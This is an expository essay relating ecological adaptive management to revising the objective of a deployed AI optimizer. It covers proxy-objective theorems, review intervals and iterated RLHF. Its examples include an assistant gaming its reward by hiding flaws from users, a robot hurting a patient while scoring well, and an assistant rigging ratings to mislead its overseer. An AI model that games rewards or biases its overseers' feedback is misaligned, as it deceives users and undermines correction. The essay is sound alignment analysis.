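# Learning an AI's Objective by Experiment While the AI Keeps Acting

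## Correcting an objective that is already being pursued

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. People supply the rule that computes the reward, and they seldom get it right the first time. The rule leaves out something they care about, or it counts something that usually but not always accompanies what they want. Engineers catch many of these mistakes in testing, but others are discovered only after release. Somebody then has to infer from the results what the objective should have been, while the system keeps pursuing the old one.

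Computer scientists have studied parts of this problem as reward learning. Ecologists faced a related problem decades earlier and developed *adaptive management*, which means managing a natural resource so that each decision also yields evidence for later ones. A fisheries agency cannot measure in a laboratory how many salmon a river will support, so it learns from the catches it allows. Few works combine the two fields.

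### The loop

The *overseer* is the person or body that sets an AI's objective and can change it. The *optimizer* is the AI system that acts to score well on its current objective. That objective is a *proxy objective* because it only approximates the *true objective*, which is what the overseer would want with full information. Nobody ever writes the true objective down completely. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) similarly distinguishes a proxy reward that a designer selects from a true reward that the designer knows implicitly. The definition of the true objective used here does not assume such knowledge, since an overseer may not know, even implicitly, what they would want with full information.

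For example, a hypothetical company runs an assistant that helps people with plans and small technical jobs. The company wants users to end up better off but cannot measure that directly.

1. The overseer sets a proxy objective. The company scores each conversation as 0.7 × T + 0.3 × A, where T is 1 if an automatic check finds the task complete and 0 if not, and A is the user's approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.3 is a guess.
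2. The optimizer acts. Suppose that pointing out a flaw in a user's plan raises the chance of completing the task by 0.1 but lowers approval by 0.3. Speaking up then gains 0.07 and costs 0.09, so the assistant learns to keep quiet.
3. The overseer observes outcomes. Ratings rise. Some weeks later refund requests rise too, though the company also put up its price that month.
4. The overseer revises the objective. The company cuts the weight on approval to 0.2. The same remark now gains 0.08 and costs 0.06, and the assistant starts mentioning flaws again.

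The assistant keeps optimizing throughout. While the company studies the refunds, the assistant continues to hold conversations under the old weight, and after the change every new observation comes from behaviour under the new one. The company also lacks the figures in step 2, from which it could work out that any weight below 0.25 ends the silence. It has only ratings and refunds, and a price rise makes both harder to interpret.

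Keeping quiet about a flaw is a mild case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy objective in ways the overseer did not want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write reward functions, describes a more serious case. A simulated robot meant to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

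The assistant might also bias what the company learns. If it learned to ask for a rating only after conversations that went well, the company would conclude that users were happier than they are. The company's process would be a *riggable learning process*, which is a way of learning an objective in which the optimizer, here the assistant, can shift the expected result by its own actions.

Before releasing a system, engineers already propose a reward, train the system on it, evaluate the behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one run in which a language model wrote eight candidate rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The method trained a separate controller on each reward for a million steps. The best controller succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did, and the method kept the best controller's reward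 and went on to improve it. The bad candidates harmed nobody, but an overseer correcting a live system usually has only one or a few versions in use, and its users bear the failures.

He and Dragan (2021) point out in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* that for many systems, reward design never ends, even after release. The designer of a self-driving car, for example, picks a reward that works in some test environments, finds a new environment where it produces bad driving, adds that environment to the set and designs the reward again. This keeps happening because the car will meet a road layout that nobody foresaw. According to *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), most methods for aligning AI with human wishes nevertheless assume a stable model in a fairly fixed environment, so that safety training can happen once. Leaving the objective unchanged after that causes its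 own problems, which get worse the harder the system optimizes for it.

### Asking people, and watching what happens

An overseer does not have to rely on consequences. The company could ask users what they want, have experts demonstrate good answers, or show testers two answers offline and record which they prefer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises six kinds of feedback, among them ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) includes the emergency stop. Both treat a piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options. In the second work's notation, the probability of choice $c$ is

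$$P(c \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, r_w(\psi(c))\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights of the true reward, $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that the choice points to, $r_w$ is the reward of that behaviour, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random and carries no information. At a high $\beta$, a tester who prefers the answer that mentions the flaw gives strong evidence against a large weight on approval. He and Dragan apply the same reasoning to the reward function itself: a designer's proxy is evidence about the true reward, produced by someone who was looking at a limited set of environments.

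A refund rate doesn't fit this formula because nobody chose it from a set of options to express a preference. The overseer has to work out what caused the rate before using it as evidence about the objective. A tester sees both answers, but the company sees only what users did after the assistant kept quiet, not what the same users would have done if it had spoken. The company also no longer picks the questions, since the assistant's current behaviour largely determines which situations produce any data. A sensible overseer would combine evidence from consequences with everything people are willing to say. Considering consequences alone isolates the harms that asking people can't reveal, because testers don't foresee them and users don't report them.

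### Moscow and Laxenburg

The idea that an action can both steer a system and reveal how it works comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that uses the measured outputs of a system, such as a rocket or a chemical plant, to adjust its inputs. Feldbaum (1960) introduced the theory of such actions, called *dual control*, in *Dual control theory. I*.

An adaptive controller uses only past observations, while a dual controller also takes account of the observations it is going to receive, as *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains. It can therefore accept a slightly worse result now to control the system better later. Machine learning researchers call the same idea Bayesian reinforcement learning. Research on it continues. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives a controller that adds a random disturbance to its own input while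 data are scarce and stops once it has enough. Rantzer concentrates on how the input affects the system because nobody can study that effect without using the input.

Ecologists developed adaptive management, much of it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria. IIASA's *Adaptive Environmental Management* (1978) dates the institute's work in the field to 1975 and traces it to a study of forests and their pests. The ecologist C. S. Holling led the project and collected its methods in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). The approach was largely a way of organising people. Scientists, managers and advocates met in a series of workshops, built a computer model of the problem, gathered the missing data between workshops, and returned to revise the model. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary for officials, described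 the aim as a programme that responds to its own effects as it proceeds.

Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, was deputy leader of the institute's ecology project in 1974–75. Holling's foreword to the institute's summary of Walters's book, *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), credits that period with bringing fisheries work into contact with Tjalling Koopmans's economics, George Dantzig's optimization and Howard Raiffa's decision theory. The book makes a blunter case than the workshops did. Managers of the Fraser River salmon had records for only a limited range of spawning numbers, and many curves fitted those records but gave different predictions of what would happen if more fish spawned. More research on small groups of fish could not show which curve was right. "How can you know that something will work until you try it?" Walters asks. His chapter on deliberate experiments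 opens with Feldbaum's "dual effect of control", so the engineers' idea reached the fisheries literature by name.

### Three ways of learning on the job

*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) starts from the claim that every major change in harvesting is an experiment with an uncertain outcome, whatever the agency calls it. It then distinguishes three ways to organise adaptive management.

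Under trial and error, early choices are more or less haphazard, and later ones come from the subset that gave better results. The company might try approval weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, then stay near the one that drew the fewest complaints. The company does learn, in that big mistakes tend not to recur, but Walters considers the method wasteful because past experience and theory could have narrowed the search.

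In *passive updating*, an adaptive manager uses the data to build a single best model, acts as if it were correct, and revises it as more data arrive. A passive plan can still make a large change. In 1985 the managers of the Florida Everglades adopted a very different schedule of water releases, on the hypothesis that wading birds had declined because they need a natural seasonal pattern of water. Walters and Holling class the plan as passive because it rested on that hypothesis alone. At least one species might have moved its nesting north to the Carolinas, or the birds might have depended on marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either was true, the birds would not recover and the monitoring would not show why. The company would be in the same position if it blamed the refunds on the assistant's silence, set the weight that was best on that assumption,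 and waited.

An active adaptive manager considers several rival models and chooses a policy that balances expected short-term performance against the long-term value of learning which model is right. Choosing an action partly to gain that information is called *active probing*. For example, the company might have two hypotheses, that silence caused the refunds or that the price rise did, and give a random fifth of its users an assistant with a weight of 0.1. Even if it expects 0.1 to be somewhat worse than 0.2, it might run the trial because the two hypotheses predict different refund rates in that group.

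Whether the trial is worth running depends on the *value of information*, which is how much learning something now is expected to improve later decisions. Walters warns against treating learning as good in itself. Suppose two models make different predictions about what a salmon stock would do if it fell very low, but imply the same best stock size to maintain. A manager should not harm the fishery to find out which model is correct, because the answer would not change any of the manager's decisions.

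### How far the fishery resembles the AI

The parts of the two problems can be matched roughly as follows. This matching is an inference from the two literatures and is not stated in either.

| Fishery | AI deployment | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Overseer | The company |
| Harvest rule | Proxy objective | 0.7 × T + 0.3 × A |
| Fishing fleet | Optimizer | The assistant itself |
| Stock response | Deployment outcome | Ratings, refund requests |

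The harvest rule is the loosest fit, because it limits how many fish a fleet may take, whereas a proxy objective defines success and leaves the optimizer to find the means. The fleet is a better match for the optimizer. Walters criticised fisheries science for studying the fish and neglecting the fishers, who change their behaviour in response to regulation and to the stock.

Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) make a related comparison in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*. In both fields, a decision-maker observes the state of a system, acts, receives a reward and looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum of future rewards. They see the main difference in what each field means by learning. Adaptive management keeps a set of candidate models of the ecosystem and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability among them. Much of modern reinforcement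 learning is model-free, meaning that the program learns which actions earn high rewards, often over a huge number of simulated attempts, without learning to predict how the system will behave.

They also liken active management to the training phase of reinforcement learning, when a program explores and adjusts its strategy, and passive management to the evaluation phase, when it applies the strategy it has. The likeness is only partial. A passive manager in Walters and Holling's sense keeps revising the model after every season, while the program under evaluation, as Chapman and colleagues describe it, doesn't update its strategy at all. For Walters and Holling, management is active when the manager calculates what the information is worth, and exploration in training need not involve that calculation.

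They are mainly interested in using AI to manage ecosystems, but ideas from ecosystem management have also begun to be applied to AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers draw on adaptive management when they regulate AI. Its advice concerns laws and standards rather than the objective of a particular system.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to the goal, because resource managers usually know what they want to achieve, or at least act as if they do, and are unsure about their model of the ecosystem. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), for example, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger, Walters and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for rules for fishing walleye in Alberta's lakes. They fixed three possible goals in advance: total catch, a steadier catch from year to year, and a catch in which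 only large fish count. Knowing the average weight of the fish improved the rules only under the third goal. The algorithm did not choose among the goals. The researchers note that defining them normally involves people with a stake in the fishery, and they left that process out of the study.

In an early chapter on the objectives of management, Walters finds that in practice managers often leave their objectives unstated, the parties to a fishery want different things, and most policy analyses go wrong in how they handle objectives. One case in Chapman and colleagues, a dam on the Tallapoosa River, is closer to the AI problem because the programme there tracked what local people valued as well as how the river's wildlife responded. Revising a programme's goals and assumptions as well as its actions is called *double-loop learning*. For the company, this would mean asking whether approval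 belongs in the objective at all, whereas moving the approval weight from 0.3 to 0.2 is an ordinary adjustment.

The formal methods mostly leave that outer loop to people. Reduced to its simplest form, a manager's decision in adaptive management is to pick the action $u$ that maximises

$$\sum_m p(m)\, V(u \mid m),$$

where $m$ runs over the rival models, $p(m)$ is the probability of each, and $V$ is an agreed measure of long-term value, such as total catch. An overseer who doubts the objective too has to average over candidate objectives $w$ as well:

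$$\sum_{m,w} p(m,w)\, V_w(u \mid m).$$

A season of catch data changes how likely each model is, because the models predict different catches. It does not directly change how likely each objective is, since the number of fish that return does not depend on what the manager wants. Similarly, the company's refund figures can show how users react when the assistant keeps quiet, but they are evidence about the right weight for approval only if the company already has some view of how refunds relate to whether its users are better off.

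## Why a fixed objective fails and what regular revision can guarantee

If the company could see everything that matters about its users and knew what each part was worth, it could easily judge how well the assistant was doing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse an overseer with roughly that much knowledge. They ask what happens if the objective stays fixed anyway, and how much a regular chance to change it would help.

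### The model

A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute the overseer cares about. The true objective is the overseer's utility $U(s)$, which rises with each attribute. Resources are scarce, so a cost function $c(s)$, which also rises with each attribute, must stay at or below zero. Each attribute $s_i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$.

The proxy objective depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The optimizer starts from some initial state and moves step by step through possible states, bringing the proxy ever closer to its highest possible value. The overseer knows nothing else about the optimizer's route.

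By Theorem 1, if the optimizer settles in some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower one of these attributes a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so it would not have settled. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom (1991) with an earlier, related result in economics, that agents distort their effort towards the tasks a principal can measure.

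An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it is:

- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set $\{s : c(s) \le 0,\ U(s) \ge u\}$ is compact (closed and bounded) for every utility level $u$.
- At least one unnamed attribute has a low enough floor.

Pursuing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to any given level, however low, if both conditions hold and the floor is low enough for that level. This happens whatever route the optimizer follows. The compactness condition is natural where returns diminish. Trading diversity for revenue may be worthwhile at first, but the optimizer keeps trading after it stops being worthwhile.

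### A recommender system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$). Utility is $A + B + C + D$. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model requires $A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2$ to be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only $A$ and $B$.

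Take (1, 1, 7, 7) as the starting point, chosen for easy arithmetic, and suppose the system raises $A$ and $B$ equally to $x$ while $C$ and $D$ fall equally. Then $C$ and $D$ are each $\sqrt{50 - x^2}$, and utility is

$$2x + 2\sqrt{50 - x^2}.$$

| $A$ and $B$ | $C$ and $D$ | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 2 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
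| 5 | 5.0 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 14 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. Utility rises with it for more than half of the way, so a designer who compared the two at $x = 3$ would find both going up. The trade-off is worst in the last row, where revenue and engagement each gain another 0.07 while diversity and well-being each fall by a whole point.

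### How general the failure is

Utility in this example stops falling at 14.1 because the attributes cannot go below zero. If the system had started at (1, 1, 1, 9.8), where utility is 12.8, the same fixed proxy would have left the designers better off. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, raises this as a general weakness of Theorem 2. The theorem establishes that the loss would be large if the floors were low, but they might not be. Neth also finds the compactness condition too strict because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can fail even when utility has such a limit.

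Neth's replacement is a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unnamed attribute start above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the start. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that pursuing the proxy to the end leaves the overseer worse off than doing nothing. The recommender does not quite meet the condition, since a system with no diversity and 5.8 of every other attribute has a utility of 17.3, above the starting utility of 16. But the proxy drives both diversity and well-being to zero, and no state with both at zero has a utility above 14.1. For a fixed proxy, it is therefore enough to compare the start with the states where every unnamed attribute is at its floor.

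Neth also suggests two measures of the loss. The fixed proxy leaves the designers 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 worse off than in the best possible state, and 1.9 worse off than at the starting point. The designers should find out the true objective and pursue it if doing so would itself lose them less than 5.9.

A proxy that includes every attribute can also fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that depend on all the right attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. It proves that every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the outcome of some such proxy, including the one of these states that the overseer likes least. In one example, a restaurant's AI has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it still sacrifices satisfaction completely.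 In the recommender example, a proxy that counts all four attributes but gives ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the others ends at a utility of 12.8, which is worse than leaving diversity and well-being out.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not estimate how often training would produce one. The original model also assumes that attributes conflict, because its cost function rises with each one. If good engagement tended to improve well-being in the states a system can reach, rewarding engagement would do less harm, at least until the system became capable enough to raise engagement without improving well-being.

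### Reviewing the objective at intervals

In the interactive version of the model, the overseer looks at the state of the world after every interval of length $\delta$, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimizer off.

Regular revision alone guarantees very little. Between two reviews, the optimizer might raise ad revenue slightly and destroy most of the diversity, and its score would still go up. If the optimizer might do this, the overseer can guarantee a gain of zero at best, by switching the system off at once (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, an optimizer that wastes nothing. It may still cut diversity, but only to get more of something the proxy includes.

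The overseer also needs to know which attributes to name. The model ranks them by *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial c / \partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute $i$. In the recommender example this is $1/(2s_i)$, so whatever is scarcest matters most. At (1, 1, 7, 7), resources are worth seven times as much in revenue or engagement as in diversity or well-being.

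Theorem 3 covers an overseer who names the $J$ most sensitive attributes and whose proxy scores them as $U$ would with all other attributes held at their current values. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient move that raises this proxy also raises utility. An efficient optimizer raises the named attributes by lowering the unnamed ones, which shifts resources to where they add more utility. This gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from treating the sensitivities as constant grows with the square of the distance, so the gain exceeds the error for short moves.

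If the optimizer's speed stays below $\varepsilon$, it travels less than $\varepsilon\delta$ between reviews, and Proposition 4 guarantees improvement as long as every state within that distance lies inside the safe neighbourhood. An optimizer that moves twice as fast therefore needs reviews twice as often.

Suppose $x$ rises steadily and the overseer checks each time it has risen by 1. Utility goes from 16 to 17.6, 18.8, 19.7 and then 20. At $x = 5$ utility is equally sensitive to all four attributes, so the overseer has no reason to favour any of them, and the system stops at the peak.

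An overseer who checks every 3 units sees a utility of 16 and then 19.7 at $x = 4$. Revenue and engagement are still the most sensitive attributes at that point, so choosing them again looks right. By the next review, $x$ is 7 and utility is back at 16. The overseer can switch to rewarding diversity and well-being, but if those also rise by 3 between reviews, utility goes to 19.7, then back to 16, and the cycle repeats even though every choice of attributes was correct when the overseer made it.

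The safe distance also shrinks as the optimizer advances. From $x = 1$ the optimizer can go 6 units before utility falls below its starting value, but from $x = 4$ it can go only 1.8. A review schedule that is safe at first can later become unsafe, so the overseer may have to review more often, or slow the optimizer down, when the results look best.

Even frequent reviews may not reach the best state, because the guarantee no longer holds once the $J + 1$ most sensitive attributes tie. This happens at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where utility is 19.2, if the designers can still name only two attributes. Revenue, engagement and diversity tie, so no two of them are clearly the most sensitive, although moving resources from well-being to any of the three would raise utility.

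Proposition 5 removes this obstacle with a further assumption, that the optimizer leaves every unnamed attribute exactly where it is. The overseer then names the most and the least sensitive attribute at each review:

1. Rewarding revenue and well-being evens them out at 5.8 each, and utility rises to 19.7.
2. Rewarding engagement and revenue brings both to 5, and utility rises to 19.8.
3. Rewarding diversity and well-being brings those to 5 as well, and utility reaches 20.

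Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state whenever $U$ is concave and $c$ is convex, which roughly means that returns never increase. They acknowledge that leaving unnamed attributes alone would be hard in practice, since nobody has a list of them. Leaving them alone can also be undesirable, and a referee in the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), gives the example of a growing tree. If the proxy does not mention the tree's height, an optimizer that must keep the height constant has to keep cutting the tree.

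### An overseer who knows less

The same referee objects that nobody can compute the sensitivities without knowing both $U$ and $c$, and that an overseer who knew $U$ could give it to the optimizer directly. Neth adds that people use proxies because some attributes are hard or impossible to measure, but that this procedure may at some point need to name any of them.

The objection is slightly too strong. An editor may know that a recommender currently lacks diversity more than anything else without having a formula for the value of diversity. But an overseer who mistakenly named diversity and well-being at (1, 1, 7, 7) would lower utility from 16 to 14.1. The theorems therefore measure how much revision helps someone who already knows what to revise. The NeurIPS meta-review similarly commends the paper for "formalizing accepted lore", but notes a concern about how far the results apply to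 current real-world settings.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests repeated revision with an overseer who does not know the correct objective at the start. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains a language model to score well on it. In the paper's simulation, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the people, and much smaller reward models served as proxies for it. Each round collected new choices between the latest language model's answers, trained a new proxy on them, and trained the language model to score well on that proxy.

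After one round, the models that had moved furthest from their starting point scored below zero on the true reward. Four rounds of revision prevented this, but the gains flattened after about three, and a small gap between proxy and true reward remained after the fourth in every design tested.

The best results came from resetting the language model to its original state at the start of each round and training the new proxy on all the choices collected so far. When the model instead continued from the previous round, it exploited the proxy again in the second round and never recovered, averaging a true score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimizer follows a new proxy at once, whatever it did before. But a trained model can retain behavior learned under the old objective, so correcting the proxy may not be enough when a system keeps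 acting while its overseer revises the objective.

Slow adaptation also gives the overseer a reason not to review too soon. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and another to check its answers, while a separate program adjusted the rewards of both. Because that program gets only noisy samples of performance, it keeps each set of rewards constant while the two models adapt, then freezes the models to measure the results before choosing the next set. The method cut false answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%.

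An overseer who reviews before the optimizer has adapted judges the new objective by behaviour learned under the old one. Because of noise, the overseer might also need many observations to detect a small change in utility, such as the recommender's change of only 0.3 between $x = 4$ and $x = 5$. Adaptation and noise therefore set a shortest useful interval between reviews. If that is longer than the longest safe interval, which the speed limit sets, the overseer has to slow the optimizer down.

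Neth considers a rule that requires much less knowledge, since the overseer needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling. The overseer pursues the best available proxy, stops as soon as utility falls, and then looks for a better proxy. With reviews at every unit of $x$, the overseer passes the peak, sees utility drop from 20 to 19.5, and stops, having lost little. But Neth warns that a proxy's effects may take time to appear. If each reading arrives one review late, the overseer learns of the drop only at $x = 7$, when utility is back at 16 and the whole gain has been lost.

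The rule can also stop a proxy that is working. In the model, only the optimizer changes the world. Neth points out that in reality a natural disaster or a hostile party could lower utility while the proxy was helping, just as the price rise may have caused the company's refund requests.

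## What the results of deployment can reveal about the objective

Even if nothing else in the world changed, a disappointing result would not show the overseer what went wrong. The result depends on what the optimizer does with the objective, what that behaviour does to the world, and how good the resulting state of the world is, and the overseer is unsure about all three. Write $\theta$ for the proxy objective, $b$ for behaviour, $o$ for the outcome and $w$ for a candidate true objective. The value that the overseer can expect from setting $\theta$ is then

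$$\sum_{b,o} P(b \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid b)\, U_w(o).$$

The overseer can be wrong about any of the three factors, and a single outcome figure mixes them together.

### One refund figure, three explanations

Suppose 1,000 users a month bring the company's assistant a flawed plan. While the assistant kept quiet, 200 of these plans failed, and those 200 users asked for their money back. The company then cut the approval weight from 0.3 to 0.2. It expected the assistant to warn 800 of the 1,000 users, and it expected a warning to halve the chance of failure, from 20% to 10%. Failures and refunds should then have dropped to 120, made up of 80 warned users and 40 others. A month later the company still counts 200 refunds. Several stories fit:

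- The assistant kept the habit of silence that it had learned under the old weight, and warned nobody.
- The assistant warned 800 users, who ignored it, so their plans failed as often as before.
- The assistant warned 800 users and failures did fall to 120. Another 80 users dropped a hopeless plan because of the warning and asked for a refund because they no longer needed the assistant. The company counted them as failures.

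| Where the error lies | Users warned | Plans that failed | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| What warnings do | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| How good the result is | 800 | 120 | 200 |

The company could read the transcripts to see whether the assistant warns people. If it does, the company could follow up on the plans to see whether warnings prevent failures, ideally by comparing users it had randomly assigned to the old and new weights. Without these checks, the company might cut the approval weight again, which could help if the assistant still doesn't warn people but would be a mistake if the new weight is already working.

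In the last case, the company also failed to foresee that users would drop their plans, which is a mistake about the world. But even if it had predicted all 80 of those refunds, it would still have had to decide whether to count them as harm, and it could not decide that from the transcripts and the follow-up alone.

### Why an outcome needs a judge

As with a season's catch data, outcomes alone give no evidence for one objective over another. Suppose the company gives 50% probability to the view that the assistant has served a user well when the user drops a bad plan, and 50% to the view that it has let the user down. Those probabilities stay the same however many users drop bad plans.

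A person's evaluation can break the tie between the two views. Suppose such a user would report being glad of the warning with probability 0.8 if the first view is right and 0.3 if the second is. One glad answer then raises the probability of the first view from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The company has to assume both of those probabilities, based on how well it thinks a user's answer reflects what is good for the user. Deployment still helped, because without it the company might never have thought to ask about dropped plans.

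### Ducks under four models

The American system for regulating duck hunting has faced all three unknowns for three decades. Each year the US Fish and Wildlife Service sets limits on the season and the daily bag, and the states choose their own seasons within them. Williams and Johnson (1995) report in *Adaptive Management and the Regulation of Waterfowl Harvests* that officials had at various times tried to maximise the average harvest, to keep the harvest steady and to keep the duck population steady, and that the regulations had achieved none of these aims. The Service also loosened the rules when ducks were plentiful and tightened them when ducks were scarce, which made it very hard to separate the effects of hunting from those of the environment.

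The Service adopted adaptive harvest management in 1995. Williams and Nichols (2001), in *Systems identification and the adaptive management of waterfowl in the United States*, list its four elements: a short menu of rules (such as restrictive, moderate and liberal), an objective function, a set of population models, and a weight for each model. The main models concerned mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. There were four, because the Service combined two possible answers to each of two questions:

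- Does hunting add to other deaths, or do fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters take more? Biologists call these *additive* and *compensatory* mortality.
- As the population grows, does reproduction fall a little or a lot? These are weak and strong *density dependence*.

Each model predicts next year's population from this year's state $x_t$ (ducks and habitat) and the chosen rules $a_t$. After the next survey, Bayes' rule updates the weight of model $i$:

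$$p_{t+1}(i) = \frac{p_t(i)\,P_i(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)}{\sum_j p_t(j)\,P_j(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)}.$$

In a simplified example, two models start with equal weights. The additive model predicts 8 million mallards, the compensatory model predicts 9 million, and predictions typically miss by 0.6 million. If the survey finds 8.4 million, that count is 1.3 times as likely under the additive model as under the compensatory model, so the additive model's weight rises only from 50% to 57%.

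The real weights also moved slowly. In 2003 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave weak density dependence a weight of 91% and additive mortality 58%. The Service's 2008 report put them at 85% and 62%. *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2021), its report for the 2022 season, put them at more than 99% and 72%, using counts only up to 2019 because the pandemic had stopped the main surveys in 2020 and 2021. From 2003 to 2019, the odds in favour of additive mortality, which biologists had debated for decades, rose only from about 1.4 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. The Service used passive updating, which can get stuck on a wrong estimate.

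Reweighting the models also cannot fix an error they all share. In 2002, for example, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had to correct an 11% bias in its estimates of how fast these mallards multiply.

In 2022 the Service replaced the four models with a single model that estimates the strength of each effect. A rough calculation from the estimates in *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the report for the 2025 season, suggests that the truth lies between the original hypotheses. Hunting appears to reduce survival less than it would if nothing offset the losses, about 60% as much for adult males and about half as much for adult females. The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mid-continent mallards, and the liberal rules were the optimal choice for 2025.

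The argument over causes has continued. The hunting site Split Reed reported in *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) that the total number of breeding ducks had barely changed, at 33.4 million, despite the fall in mallards. In a season outlook from Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with many hunters among its members, several panellists blamed drought and habitat loss and denied that hunting rules were responsible. According to the outlook, the Service will probably recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. The dispute is about how hunting affects the population, so more data can in principle settle it.

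### From the size of the harvest to the hunters

Williams and Nichols name four sources of uncertainty: the environment, imprecise counts, imperfect control over the harvest, and biology. Imperfect control resembles the company's doubt about what its assistant will do, and uncertainty about biology resembles its doubt about what warnings achieve. None concerns the objective, which the programme took as given. At that stage the harvest counted towards the objective, but counted for less when hunting was likely to push the population below the goal in the North American Waterfowl Management Plan, an agreement among the United States, Canada and Mexico.

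The two men who proposed the programme in 1995 later helped write critiques of its objective. Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, write that the written objective was to maximise the long-term harvest, but managers had come to care more about whether hunters were satisfied and kept taking part. Johnson and Pine (2026), in *Governing for Learning*, call the maximum sustainable harvest "a poor surrogate" for what the people involved valued.

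The evidence that prompted this change came from people. Duck counts could show whether a harvest was sustainable, but not whether a larger one made hunting more worthwhile. Williams and Brown describe working groups and surveys that brought social aims into the waterfowl plan, and they give changing attitudes among the people affected as a reason to revisit objectives. There was a warning sign at the start, when Williams and Johnson noted in 1995 that the number of waterfowl hunters had declined somewhat. The objective they suggested weighed hunting opportunity against the size of the duck population but did not count hunters.

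The management of Florida's alligators is a more direct example of how an outcome can lead to a new objective. Williams and Brown recount that managers first aimed to avoid a decline in the population. The population grew, the public complained about nuisance alligators, and the managers changed the aim to keeping numbers within 25% of their 1980s level. The growth was a success under the old objective, and it became evidence against that objective only when people complained.

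The duck programme has changed less than its managers' views. A 2012 revision of the waterfowl plan recognised the social side of hunting and called for managers to bring harvest and habitat programmes together. The Service has also changed the set of rules it chooses from to give hunters more opportunities. But in the 2024 report, the basic objective for mid-continent mallards is still the largest long-term harvest.

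The Service has mostly added other aims as limits on that calculation. In 2003, at the request of the regional councils that advise it, the Service ruled out closing the season while there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. The threshold is now 4.75 million because the Service no longer counts Alaska's mallards in this group. A new interim strategy for northern pintails, another duck, also aims to encourage people to hunt. Its calculation still maximises the harvest, but the strategy guarantees an open season whenever surveys find at least 1.2 million birds and allows a daily bag of three under some conditions.

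The pintail strategy seems to assume that open seasons and bigger bags keep people hunting. The Service could check part of this assumption, since its hunter surveys already record days spent hunting. Measuring hunters' satisfaction would require new monitoring, and Williams and Brown add that someone would first have to work out which measures to use.

### Single, double and triple loops

Williams and Brown take the terms single- and double-loop learning from the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, which they also call technical learning, managers act, monitor the result, update their confidence in each model and act again. In double-loop or institutional learning, managers occasionally interrupt this cycle to reconsider the objectives, the available actions, the models, the monitoring and the choice of people to consult.

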